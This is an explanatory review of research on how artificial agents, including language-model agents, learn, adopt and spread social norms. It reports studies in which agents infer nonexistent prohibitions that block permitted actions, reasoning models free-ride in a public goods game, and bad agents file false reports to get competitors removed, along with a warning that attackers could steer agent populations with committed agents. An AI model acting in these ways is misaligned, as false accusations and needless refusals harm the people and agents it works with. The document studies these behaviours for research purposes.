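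In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and chose among 68 candidate norms, five of which the agents followed. By the end, it had found 83% of those five, counting a norm as found if the learner was at least 95% sure of it. But only 32% of all the candidates it was that sure of were norms the agents followed.

Some of the surplus norms were near-duplicates. "Act when the river is over 40% dirty" overlaps with "act when it is over 30% dirty", but the learner updated each candidate separately, so accepting one did not lower its confidence in the other. Each false norm rules out a permitted action, which is a drawback even if believing too many norms seems safer than believing too few. A taxi that learned norms this way might refuse to stop in places where anyone may stop.

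### Learning from public sanctions

An agent can also learn to stay out of trouble without forming any belief about a norm. In model-free reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually favours the actions that have been rewarded. Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions with no central authority. The agent observes who gets punished and for what, and acquires a tendency to behave in certain ways. Li and colleagues cite this study to support the view that such sanctions can benefit society.

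Model-free norm learning needs millions of steps, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare with 300 for their own learner, although their method requires more computation at each step. They also point out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it. Model-free learning does not separate the two. A taxi trained by honking would avoid the bus lane, but it could not explain the rule to its operator or predict whether the rule applied on a different street. Alcaraz raises the same concern about learning from data or by trial and error in general, since neither guarantees what the system has learned.

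### Hard cases

A prohibition that nobody breaks produces no punishments, so a method that learns from punishments will miss it. An observer that learns from avoidance can find it, but may also find prohibitions that don't exist. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner inferred a rule against moving while the river was more than 55% dirty. The other agents kept cleaning the river, so it never got that dirty and they never had the chance to break such a rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". A learner can also underestimate the probability of a real duty if the duty is hard to carry out. A farmer in the game had to pay its cleaner in apples, which meant chasing the cleaner around the map. The farmer often failed, and after 300 steps the learner gave the duty a probability of only 0.4.

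Habits cause a related error. Suppose the bus lane is full of potholes, so that drivers stay out with probability 0.95 whether or not there is a norm. Each driver who stays out then multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.95, which is 1, and the taxi's belief should remain at 0.1 however many it sees. A taxi that didn't know about the potholes would keep using 0.5 and soon become almost certain of a rule that might not exist. The taxi needs a different kind of evidence, such as how people react when someone uses the lane, because watching more drivers stay out won't correct the error.

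A norm may also apply to only some of the people the agent is watching. In a city that lets taxis use the bus lane, a driverless taxi surrounded by private cars would learn to stay out of the lane, a rule that does not apply to it. If it learns only from other taxis, it has fewer examples. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran a second experiment with six agents, two in each role, in which a novice replaced each agent that died. Novices could learn the general ban on overpicking apples from every other agent, and the ban survived even when agents lived only 50 steps. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, and the group lost its role-specific duties even when agents lived 600 steps. The experiment's design contributed to this loss, because every ten steps agents re-drew the set of norms they followed, and they often abandoned a duty halfway through.

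Norms also change, and an agent that gives old evidence full weight adapts slowly. Suppose the taxi has watched 50 drivers stay out of the lane when the city opens it to everyone, and half the drivers begin to use it. Using the arithmetic from the worked example, the taxi would have to watch about 36 more drivers before its belief fell to one half. An agent can discount older observations, but then it forgets rules that rarely come up. Savarimuthu's agents re-check their stored norms at intervals and delete those that no longer have evidence behind them, so they can also lose a rule that people obey so well that nobody gets punished.

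Justified violations are the hardest case for an agent that may have to commit them itself. Suppose the sixth driver entered the bus lane to let an ambulance through. If the taxi registered only the entry, its belief in the norm would fall from 0.73 to 0.22. The other drivers would approve and stay silent, and their silence would lower the belief further, to 0.10. The taxi avoids this error if it knows that, say, nine drivers in ten would make way for an ambulance whether or not the norm existed. The entry is then no evidence about the norm, and the belief stays at 0.73.

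To make that correction, the taxi needs to know which reasons override the norm. Alcaraz notes that these reasons, and the further reasons that can put a norm back in force, may be even harder to find than the norm itself. Morris-Martin and colleagues mention agents that break one norm to keep another, so the agent's reason doesn't have to be an emergency.

Even a taxi that has learned to expect drivers to make way for ambulances can't tell from their behaviour whether the traffic code contains an exception for this or the drivers are breaking it for a good reason. The difference would appear only later, as a fine or a duty to report, which a passing car is unlikely to see.

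### NormGym

Most earlier tests of language models and norms used familiar social conventions, which a model may have memorized from its training text. Li and colleagues built NormGym to test whether a model can learn a norm it could not have memorized. A newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a simple grid world, such as a café or library, with one hidden norm. The newcomer has to reach a place, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave.

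The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary and fall into four families:

- Access norms limit where an agent may go, such as a ban on leaving by the left door.
- Procedure norms limit how or when it may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms share out space, for instance by giving each shirt colour its own exit.

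An agent can always break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then marks the agent for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each violation and earns only 10 for each goal, so it never gains by breaking the norm. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm during the learning phase, so there are always some punishments to learn from. The test therefore doesn't cover prohibitions that nobody breaks.

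Learning lasts 200 steps in the café. At each step, a language model chooses a move and writes down what it thinks the norm is. The model then acts on its final statement, without revising it, in three new episodes in the café and three in another building. The shortest route in every test episode breaks the norm, so an agent can't succeed by luck. Joint success means reaching both goals without violating the norm.

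| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in another building |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Best model-free reinforcement learner | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The last row shows that the main difficulty is finding the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the norm in about nine out of ten episodes when told the rule, but in fewer than half when it had to find the rule itself. The reinforcement learner trained for a million steps on each norm, yet it had little success in the café and almost none elsewhere, which suggests that it had learned about particular places rather than a rule. Scores also varied by norm family. Claude Opus 5 reached 69.4% on access norms but only 30.3% on allocation norms,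 some of which depend on an agent's social group.

Human participants scored 88.0%, but this figure uses only the best result for each of the 25 norms, with an average of about four participants per norm. It shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how an average person would compare with the models.

The models learned mostly from their own mistakes. Their stated beliefs improved most after they were punished themselves, less after they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must not move within six cells of an agent from another group. It kept this belief for 56 steps, while other agents made 173 such moves without punishment, and gave it up only after it was penalized itself. Any Bayesian learner with sensible probabilities would have dropped the belief much sooner. Learning this way is a problem for a taxi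 or a care robot, because somebody bears the consequences of each mistake.

The models also inferred too many rules, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner did. In Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% of the separate rules were neither stated nor implied by the real norm. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules and graded the beliefs throughout, although it was one of the models under test. Human raters who checked a sample of its grades agreed with about 70% of them.

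Li and colleagues also tested whether shared habits would mislead GPT-5.6 Sol. They took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra behaviour that nobody punished, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit itself for the norm. In one of the two failures, it took the pauses as a sign of queueing and missed the rule about doors. The test covered only norms the model had already mastered, so habits may mislead it more on others.

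Training helped only a little. The best of four training methods raised a small model from 0% to 13.7% on norms it had not seen, and the model still barely revised its beliefs after watching others. Real communities would be harder than NormGym, where the norm never changes and every violation brings immediate, public punishment, so the newcomer never has to interpret silence or a rule broken for a good reason.

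## Why would an agent accept a norm it has recognised?

An agent that recognises a norm believes that a community expects something, but that belief alone gives it no reason to comply. Suppose a driverless taxi has worked out that the human drivers at a station expect driverless cars to wait round the back. It can now predict which cars they will honk at, but it has to adopt the norm before it plans to wait round the back itself. Adopting the norm means accepting it as a reason to form its own goals.

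### From a belief to a goal

In *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998), Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum proposed that an autonomous agent accepts a norm only if doing so serves a goal it already has. The agent gets there in three steps:

1. It believes that the norm exists.
2. It believes that the norm applies to it. A taxi with a human safety driver might conclude that the rule about driverless cars doesn't.
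3. It believes that keeping the norm would help it achieve an existing goal, such as picking up passengers without other drivers boxing it in. It then forms a normative goal, here to wait round the back.

A normative goal lasts only as long as the agent believes the norm binds it. If the drivers dropped their rule, the taxi would stop going round the back, but it would keep charging its battery whatever they expected.

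The agent can decline the norm at any step. At the first two, it can dispute that the norm exists or that the norm applies to it. At the third, it can accept both and still refuse because the norm doesn't serve its goals. An agent built to obey every norm it detects would skip the third step.

The goal in the third step can be unselfish, such as another person's comfort, or simply that people respect norms. This flexibility could make the account empty, because an observer can explain any acceptance by supposing a goal behind it. Software is easier to check than a person, because its designer can list its goals in advance. If a taxi adopts a norm that serves none of those goals, the adoption doesn't fit the account.

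### Reasons for adoption

Earlier work on voluntary adoption, including Conte's, also described when an agent should refuse a norm. In *Social Power and Norms*, López y López (2003) lists the grounds: the issuer has no authority, lacks competence in the matter or has no authority over this agent, the context is wrong, or the norm serves the issuer's private interest instead of the group's. She finds these grounds too restrictive as a general test. People can have good reasons to adopt a norm that differ from the issuer's reasons for issuing it. For example, employees adopt rules that a businessman issues for his own profit, and armed robbers follow a gang leader who shares the loot unequally.

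Her own test requires that the norm applies to the agent, that the agent has not already adopted it, and that the issuer has some power it can use over the agent in the situation. She identifies eight kinds of reason. The taxi examples here are invented.

| Reason to adopt | Why the taxi might agree to wait round the back |
|---|---|
| Threat | The other drivers will box it in if it doesn't |
| Exchange | They will let it merge at the exit in return |
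| Mutual support | The rule helps taxis in a group whose members help each other |
| Reciprocation | The drivers who benefit made room for it last week |
| Authority | The city council issued the rule |
| Punishment | It jumped the queue, and waiting there is the set penalty |
| Reward | It owes a place at the front to a driver who has earned one by keeping a rule |
| Existing duty | It has already agreed to keep the front bay free for disabled passengers |

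The first four reasons come from the agents' circumstances and the last four from the norms of an institution. When it faces a threat or is offered an exchange, the agent uses its current preferences to compare the importance of its goals. It gives in to a threat only if the threatened goals matter more than the goals it would sacrifice by following the norm. When it faces a punishment, it checks that the demand matches the penalty for the norm it broke. For example, an official who may send a queue-jumper to the back of the queue could not also demand its next fare.

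In López y López's model, members of a society cannot ignore an authority's orders unless they leave, so their autonomy lies largely in deciding whether to stay. An agent stays if membership serves goals that matter more to it than those its duties obstruct, or if it has ties to other members. *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, makes having reasons to stay a separate condition for adopting a norm and treats it as the sign that the decision is autonomous. But leaving isn't a realistic choice for a taxi licensed in only one city. The paper also requires the issuer to be a recognised authority, which brings back part of the restriction that the thesis had criticised.

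### Adopting a norm without always keeping it

López y López and colleagues separate adoption, which adds a norm to the agent's store, from two later processes. When the norm's conditions arise, the agent deliberates and marks the norm as intended or rejected. It then adds the goals that the intended norms require and drops any goals that those norms, or the penalties for rejected ones, would obstruct.

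An agent that rejects a norm on one occasion still keeps it in its store of norms. López y López gives the example of a robot lawnmower that has a norm to keep away from lakes, but can avoid hitting a child only by veering towards a lake. It should reject the norm on that occasion. A lawnmower that had never adopted the norm might make the same turn, but it would have no reason to avoid the lake the next day. How an agent should weigh an adopted norm in a particular case is a separate problem.

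### Keeping a norm without sanctions

An agent that adopts a norm only to avoid penalties has no reason to follow it when nobody is watching. Internalising the norm removes this dependence on outside enforcement. EMIL-I-A, an agent architecture for simulating norms, models how agents internalise them.

An EMIL-I-A agent first comes to believe that a norm exists, that it applies to the agent, and that others respond to violations. It then calculates whether to comply. In the simulations, agents broke a norm if they put the chance of a penalty at 30% or lower.

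The agent also tracks the norm's salience, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how prominent the norm seems in the group. Salience starts at 0.5 when the agent first recognises the norm, and cues then raise or lower it.

| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps or breaks the norm itself | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| Neighbours keep the norm | +0.33 |
| Neighbours break it and nobody penalises them | −0.66 |
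| A penalty without an explanation | +0.33 |
| A penalty with a message that someone broke a norm | +0.99 |
| Someone states the norm | +0.99 |

One unpunished violator cancels out two neighbours who comply. A penalty counts three times as much when it comes with an explanation, because a driver who blocks a taxi's path without saying why might just be in a bad mood.

The agent internalises the norm once its salience reaches 1 and the agent has made the same decision at least ten times in a row. It then complies without calculating. If the bus-lane camera broke, a taxi that was still calculating might start using the lane, while one that had internalised the norm would stay out.

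The theory behind EMIL-I-A also includes two deeper levels. At one, the norm turns into a personal preference, as when someone who gave up meat for ethical reasons comes to dislike the taste. At the other, following the norm becomes a habit, as it is for a driver who brakes at a red light without thinking. EMIL-I-A is meant to model only the shallowest level, at which agents follow the norm as an end in itself, although its agents already skip the decision whether to comply, much as they would with a habit.

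Internalisation is reversible because the agent keeps updating the norm's salience. The agent drops the norm if the norm's salience falls to 0 and a rival norm for the same situation has become more salient. It can also break an internalised norm in an emergency. Each type of emergency has a preset salience, and the agent breaks the norm if that salience is higher than the norm's.

### The market simulation

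The designers tested EMIL-I-A in a simulated market of 50 agents that asked each other for computing services. Sharing a service kept the provider busy for a while, so a selfish agent did best by asking and never sharing. The two competing norms were to always share when asked and to share only when able to offer high quality. Each simulation ran for 20,000 steps, and the designers averaged the results over 25 runs.

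One experiment varied the providers' capacity and the customers' standards during the run, and the agents switched between the two norms as conditions changed. Another mixed EMIL-I-A agents with agents that learned only from their own payoffs. The success rate of transactions rose in proportion to the number of EMIL-I-A agents, because the other agents asked for services but did not share their own.

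That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of internalisation. The EMIL-I-A agents started out knowing both norms, and they punished violators without considering what they would lose by doing so, whereas the payoff learners never punished anyone. A fairer control would have been EMIL-I-A agents without the internalisation step. The designers also acknowledge that they did not show internalisation saves computing time, one of the benefits they had proposed.

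If no agents knew the norms at the start, none ever recognised one, but five agents out of 50 who knew them were enough for the others to learn and internalise them.

The agents handled emergencies correctly as long as a clear signal, such as a siren, marked them. But onlookers counted each justified violation as an unpunished one, which lowered the norm's salience. In the same way, a driver making way for an ambulance can weaken an observer's belief in a bus-lane rule. If emergencies came too often, agents went back to calculating whether to comply.

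### A society of language-model agents

Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, built what they believed was the first normative architecture for agents that run on language models. They call it CRSEC, after its modules:

- **Creation and representation.** A few agents, called norm entrepreneurs, start with norms that a language model writes to suit their characters. Each record holds the norm's wording, an importance score from 1 to 100, its type (descriptive or injunctive), and whether it is active and valid.
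- **Spreading.** An agent that sees someone break one of its norms may start a conversation about it. Others pick up norms from such conversations and from their own thoughts about what they see.
- **Evaluation.** A new norm has to pass four checks: it matches the conversation or thought it came from, it isn't a duplicate, its type is right, and it doesn't conflict with the agent's existing norms. From time to time the agent also merges its norms into more general ones.
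- **Compliance.** The language model gets the agent's norms when it writes the agent's plans, and again when it chooses actions.

The experiment placed ten agents, three of them entrepreneurs, in a café in Smallville, a simulated town from earlier research. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. The entrepreneurs opposed indoor smoking and noise, while some of the others liked to smoke or talk loudly. In all five runs, every agent had adopted the norms against smoking and noise and was following them by the end of the second simulated day. A norm of tipping after meals also emerged in every run, though more slowly. Conflicts almost disappeared. Thirty human raters' average agreement with the agents' outputs was 5.63 out of 7, but only 5.14 for the four checks.

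One of the smokers, Carlos, lit up in the café at nine in the morning. A pregnant customer asked him to stop, and he apologised and put out his cigarette. Twelve minutes later he lit another, and an entrepreneur told him the café banned smoking. By 9:17 he had adopted the norm, and the next day he followed it and reminded another smoker of it. Ren and colleagues note that this went against his own interest.

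On Conte's account, Carlos would accept the smoking ban only if it served one of his goals, such as staying on good terms with the other customers. None of the four checks tests for this. The conflict check compares a new norm only with norms the agent already holds, and ordinary agents start with none. Carlos's love of smoking was in his character description rather than among his norms, so it could not block the ban. If another smoker had first persuaded him that smoking indoors was acceptable, the same check should have rejected the ban.

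The set-up also made this result more likely. Seven of the ten agents disliked smoking from the start, and the prompt told entrepreneurs to start a conversation whenever they saw a conflict. But agents also adopted some norms that nobody had planted, such as maintaining a healthy environment. Opinion on tipping was evenly split, with two entrepreneurs in favour and one against, so a prior majority cannot explain why that norm won.

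No independent replication of the café experiment appears to have been published, though later work has criticised and borrowed from it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) argues that such a detailed setting makes it hard to tell which mechanism produced the norms. It uses a simpler simulation in which agents harvest a shared resource, can punish each other, and propose and vote on norms. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) objects that CRSEC specifies its norm components explicitly, so the experiment shows agents following norms but reveals less about whether norms would arise unaided. It proposes measuring the agents' expectations of each other and testing each mechanism separately. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) reuses the idea of the creation module to turn a manager's goal into a norm, and adds a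 way to appeal.

### Whether an engineered agent accepts anything

A sceptic could say that the designer accepts the norms rather than any of these agents, because the designer chose the filter that each norm has to pass and usually the agent's goals as well.

But a designer can choose an agent's filter without choosing which norms pass through it. Suppose two taxis have the same software, and one works for a hospital with the goal of collecting patients who can't walk far. At the station, both recognise the rule about waiting round the back. The ordinary taxi adopts it to avoid trouble, but the hospital taxi does not. Their designer may never have heard of the station. If the designer had instead built in a command to obey every local rule, both would have gone round the back.

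This suggests testing for acceptance by changing an agent's goals, keeping the norm and the evidence for it the same, and seeing whether the agent's decision changes. An agent built to López y López's model can pass this test because it compares the goals a norm would serve with those it would obstruct. CRSEC's four checks fail because they don't take the agent's goals as an input, so the objection is much stronger against CRSEC than against her model.

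The sceptic can reply that the designer chose the goals too. People don't choose their upbringing either, and we still say that they accept norms. However, a manufacturer can pick a machine's goals so that it will accept certain norms, and can rewrite them later. Saying that a taxi accepted a norm therefore describes how it reached its decision, without moving responsibility from the manufacturer to the taxi. If a company gives its taxis no reason to keep rules except to avoid fines, the company is responsible when they ignore rules that nobody enforces.

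## How do norms spread among agents, including bad ones?

A newcomer can learn a norm only if the group already has it. Some norms are issued by an authority such as a city council, but many arise without anyone deciding on them, which researchers call norm emergence. Morris-Martin and colleagues say that a norm has emerged once a large share of a population chooses the same action. This definition depends only on how common the action is, so it includes harmful practices as well as useful ones.

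### The convention game

Suppose driverless taxis keep meeting head-on in lanes barely wide enough for two. Each taxi has to pull over to its own left or right before it knows what the other will do. If both choose left or both choose right, they get past and score 1 point each. If they choose differently, they block each other and lose 1 point each. Neither side is better, so the taxis only need to make the same choice.

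Four taxis, A to D, meet in changing pairs and can't communicate. After a random first choice, each does what most of its past partners did, or what its latest partner did if there is a tie.

| Round | First pair | Second pair | Pairs that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A left, B right | C left, D left | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | A right, C left | B left, D left | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | A left, D left | B left, C right | 1 of 2 |
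| 4 | A left, B left | C left, D left | 2 of 2 |

B was the only taxi that started with right. A copied B, and C copied A. After that, no taxi chose right, because most of C's partners had chosen left. From round 4 on, a taxi that tried right would lose a point. If all the first choices had been reversed, the taxis would have settled on right and scored the same.

Researchers have studied games like this since the early days of multi-agent systems. Morris-Martin and colleagues write that some researchers credit Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz with helping to establish that norms reduce disagreement and save agents from working out what to do each time. Sen and Airiau later studied games in which several combinations of actions gave equal rewards. Agents settled on each combination equally often, and they took longer to agree when they had more actions to choose from. In a similar study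 by Hu and Leung, small communities settled on different actions, so no single action spread to the whole population.

What the taxis have settled on is a convention, like keeping to the right on a crowded pavement, and not yet a norm.

### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a convention game with language models. A population was usually 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt contained the agent's last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points. It didn't mention a wider population, so agents had no incentive to seek agreement beyond their current partner.

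The experiment used Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Populations of each model settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama-2 populations did so within about 15 rounds. Llama-3 agents also reached agreement in a population of 200 and, in a separate test, when choosing from all 26 letters.

Sen and Airiau's agents settled on equally good actions equally often, but the language models did not. In a version with only the letters Q and M, a Llama-3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yet the agents settled on M in all 40 runs. The bias came from how agents responded to their history. After two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, whereas one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. A developer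 who tested only single agents with no history would have missed this preference.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one letter and introduced committed agents that always played the other. They counted the convention as overturned once 95% of recent interactions matched again. In the table, the strong letter is the one populations tended to settle on when they started with no history.

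| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the weak letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama-3.1 populations abandoned the weak letter without any committed agents. At the other extreme, 16 of 24 agents is a majority. The Llama-3 figures come from only three runs, and those agents remembered three interactions instead of five. For comparison, a 2018 experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

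If taxis behaved like the Claude agents, a company controlling five of the 24 taxis in a town could make all of them switch sides, even though the new side would be no better. Flint Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could use the same effect to steer a group of agents towards a norm of their choice.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. They also thought it trivial that agents repeat a letter that has just worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model, when asked, described the game as one against a single opponent. Repeating a successful letter is the best strategy against one opponent, but in a population it can prevent agreement, because different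 pairs start with different letters. A memorised outcome also wouldn't explain why a few committed agents could overturn a settled convention.

The reply makes it unlikely that the models were reciting a known result. They may still have learned from their training data that matching a partner is sensible, as Flint Ashery and colleagues accept, and the prompt rewarded matching anyway. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that agents can produce a convention for the whole group when each tries just to match its current partner. It used arbitrary letters and random pairing, so the thresholds may not apply to norms that people care about or to agents that mostly meet their neighbours.

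### Enforcing pointless rules

Unlike a convention, a norm such as the one against littering often depends on punishment, and people can punish almost any behaviour. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of a rule that served no purpose. Groups of eight reinforcement learners foraged for 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous. An agent that ate it began to earn only 1 point per berry a hundred steps later, and the delay made it hard to learn which kind had caused the drop.

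Agents could also punish each other with a beam that cost the user 20 points and the target 35. Köster and colleagues compared three kinds of population:

- In the first, there were no taboos.
- In the second, eating the poisonous berry changed the eater's colour in the eyes of the others. Anyone who then hit the eater with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15.
- In the third, a harmless berry had the same effect as the poisonous one. Köster and colleagues call this second taboo a silly rule.

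The agents without taboos never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. Those with one taboo learned first to punish and then to avoid the berry. Those with two taboos learned both more reliably. Later in training, they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than the agents with one taboo, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. Unlike some of the one-taboo populations, they also didn't relapse into punishing the innocent. The second taboo probably helped by giving agents more violations to see and punish early on, and so more practice.

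The populations with the silly rule earned more in total only in the middle stages of training, and each punishment of a violator lowered the group's total by 20 points. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) is a later version of the work.

A 2019 simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that silly rules, if they are easy to follow, also help by giving members frequent evidence of whether the group still enforces its rules. For example, a newcomer who sees people frown at someone wearing the wrong clothes to a funeral might infer that they would also act against a thief.

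An agent that knew nothing about the poison could not tell the useful taboo from the silly one, because breaking either brought the same mark and punishing either violation earned the same reward. The same incentives could sustain a harmful rule, though it would need more reliable punishment. Eating a forbidden berry earns 4 points and being punished loses 35, so an agent does better by obeying once the chance of punishment exceeds 4 ÷ 35, or about 11%. If a harmful rule made agents give up something worth 20 points, that chance would have to exceed about 57%.

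Köster and colleagues did not test harmful rules. They also built the taboos into the environment and rewarded agents for enforcing them, whereas people who enforce a norm often bear the burden themselves. The experiment shows that agents can learn to enforce a pointless rule when rewarded for it, but not how such a rule would arise or who would bear the burden of enforcing it.

### Sanctions among language-model agents

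In 2024, Piatti and colleagues built an early test of cooperation between language models. Their agents harvested a shared resource, and the smaller models consistently used it up. The agents could not spend their own resources to punish those who took too much.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added this option to a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. If all seven agents share one pot, each token an agent contributes returns only about 0.23 tokens (1.6 ÷ 7) to that agent, so each agent does best by contributing nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, each gets 32 tokens instead of the 20 they would keep if no one contributed.

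Before contributing, agents choose between two institutions, each with its own pot. Members of the sanctioning institution can spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The other institution has no sanctions. Gürerk and colleagues used this design with people in 2006 and found that most moved to the sanctioning institution, though many had avoided it at first.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning institution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
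|---|---|---|---|
| People in the 2006 study | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Close to 0% by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The paper's title suggests that reasoning makes models free-ride, meaning they benefit from others' contributions while giving little themselves. This fits o1-mini, which mostly avoided the sanctioning institution and wrote that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff. But o3-mini at medium effort always joined the sanctioning institution and never free-rode. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from single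 runs. All five models came from OpenAI, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the tests in early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general or about current ones.

People in the 2006 study punished more often than they rewarded, but every language model did the opposite. Punishment was costly when models used it. At high effort, o3-mini agents averaged about 37 tokens a round, including the tokens available for sanctions, compared with the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. Morris-Martin and colleagues cite a similar concern from Balke and others that, with too many enforcers, the cost of enforcement eventually exceeds its benefits.

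Agents can also misuse sanctions. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated agents that competed to market products, run chatbots or catch fish. Each environment had norms based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and agents could report each other for breaking them. Half the agents were good and half were bad. In one version, the bad agents used a model trained on unrelated bad advice and insecure code.

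At first, the system removed any agent that another agent reported. The bad agents filed false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained them to. In the marketing and chatbot environments, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, the same bad agents mostly filed accurate reports, perhaps because overfishing by others reduced their catch.

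Ye and Steinhardt then tried several ways to make the system more robust. Having a small language model check each report helped in every setting, but false reporters could try again. Removing any agent whose report failed the check discouraged this, but it also removed honest agents who had made a mistake. In one setting, this penalty did worse than removing agents at random.

The most consistent design gave each agent a reputation as a reporter:

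reputation = (2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + penalty for false reports)

The first false report adds k to the penalty, the second adds 2k, the third 3k, and so on. Every agent starts with a reputation of 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. With k = 3, one false report lowers its reputation to 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, and a second lowers it to 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17. The system then needs further reports before it checks an accusation from that agent. Because the penalty keeps growing, an agent can't make up for regular false reports by mixing in true ones. This design ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

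Better enforcement doesn't improve the norms. Ye and Steinhardt chose the norms in advance, and the checks tested only whether an agent had broken one. The same system could enforce a pointless rule just as well. It might also remove an agent that had broken a useful rule for a good reason, because the design has no separate test for justified violations.

### Why a common norm may not be worth keeping

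An agent can correctly recognise a norm that it would be better not to follow. Morris-Martin and colleagues mention research by Székely and others on areas under Mafia control, where extortion is common enough to count as a norm. A delivery robot that learned from local shopkeepers might correctly conclude that businesses there are expected to pay. Widespread payment is evidence that the norm exists and that refusing is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the payments do any good.

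A norm may also outlive its usefulness. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots may learn outdated norms from their training material and perpetuate them. For example, developers have used children's stories to teach machines which behaviour is normal, but stories from even ten years ago may contain ideas about parenting that people have since dropped. A large fleet of robots that couldn't update such a norm would behave like the committed agents in the letter game. It would keep following the norm whatever people did, and might slow or even reverse the move away from it.

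But dropping every norm that nobody can explain would be a mistake. Köster and colleagues describe how some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when cooking maize. People who do this usually say only that it is their tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. A kitchen robot that kept only the norms its owners could justify would leave out the ash.

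## How does an agent weigh a norm against its goals?

An agent that has adopted a norm still has to decide, each time the norm applies, whether to keep it. The simplest method treats the sanction as a price. The agent breaks the norm if

gain from breaking it > probability of being caught × sanction

Suppose a taxi would gain 30 by cutting across the pavement, and the fine is 200. If the police catch one offender in ten, the expected fine is 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the taxi cuts across. If they catch one in five, the expected fine is 40 and the taxi stays on the road. The gain equals the expected fine at a detection rate of 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. The 11% threshold for eating a forbidden berry came from the same calculation.

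The formula gives the wrong result for the fire engine. The taxi gains nothing by driving over the kerb to let it past, because neither the taxi nor its passenger is in the burning building. The expected fine is 20 or 40, so the taxi stays in the road. Even if the police promised never to fine anyone who made way, the gain and the expected fine would both be 0, and the risk of a scuffed wheel would keep the taxi where it is. But if no police were about, the formula would have the taxi drive over the kerb to save its passenger two minutes.

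A designer could fix this case by adding the fire engine's progress to the taxi's gains, at a value of, say, 1,000. The taxi would then move, but only because someone had already judged how much the fire engine matters and supplied that value as an input to the formula.

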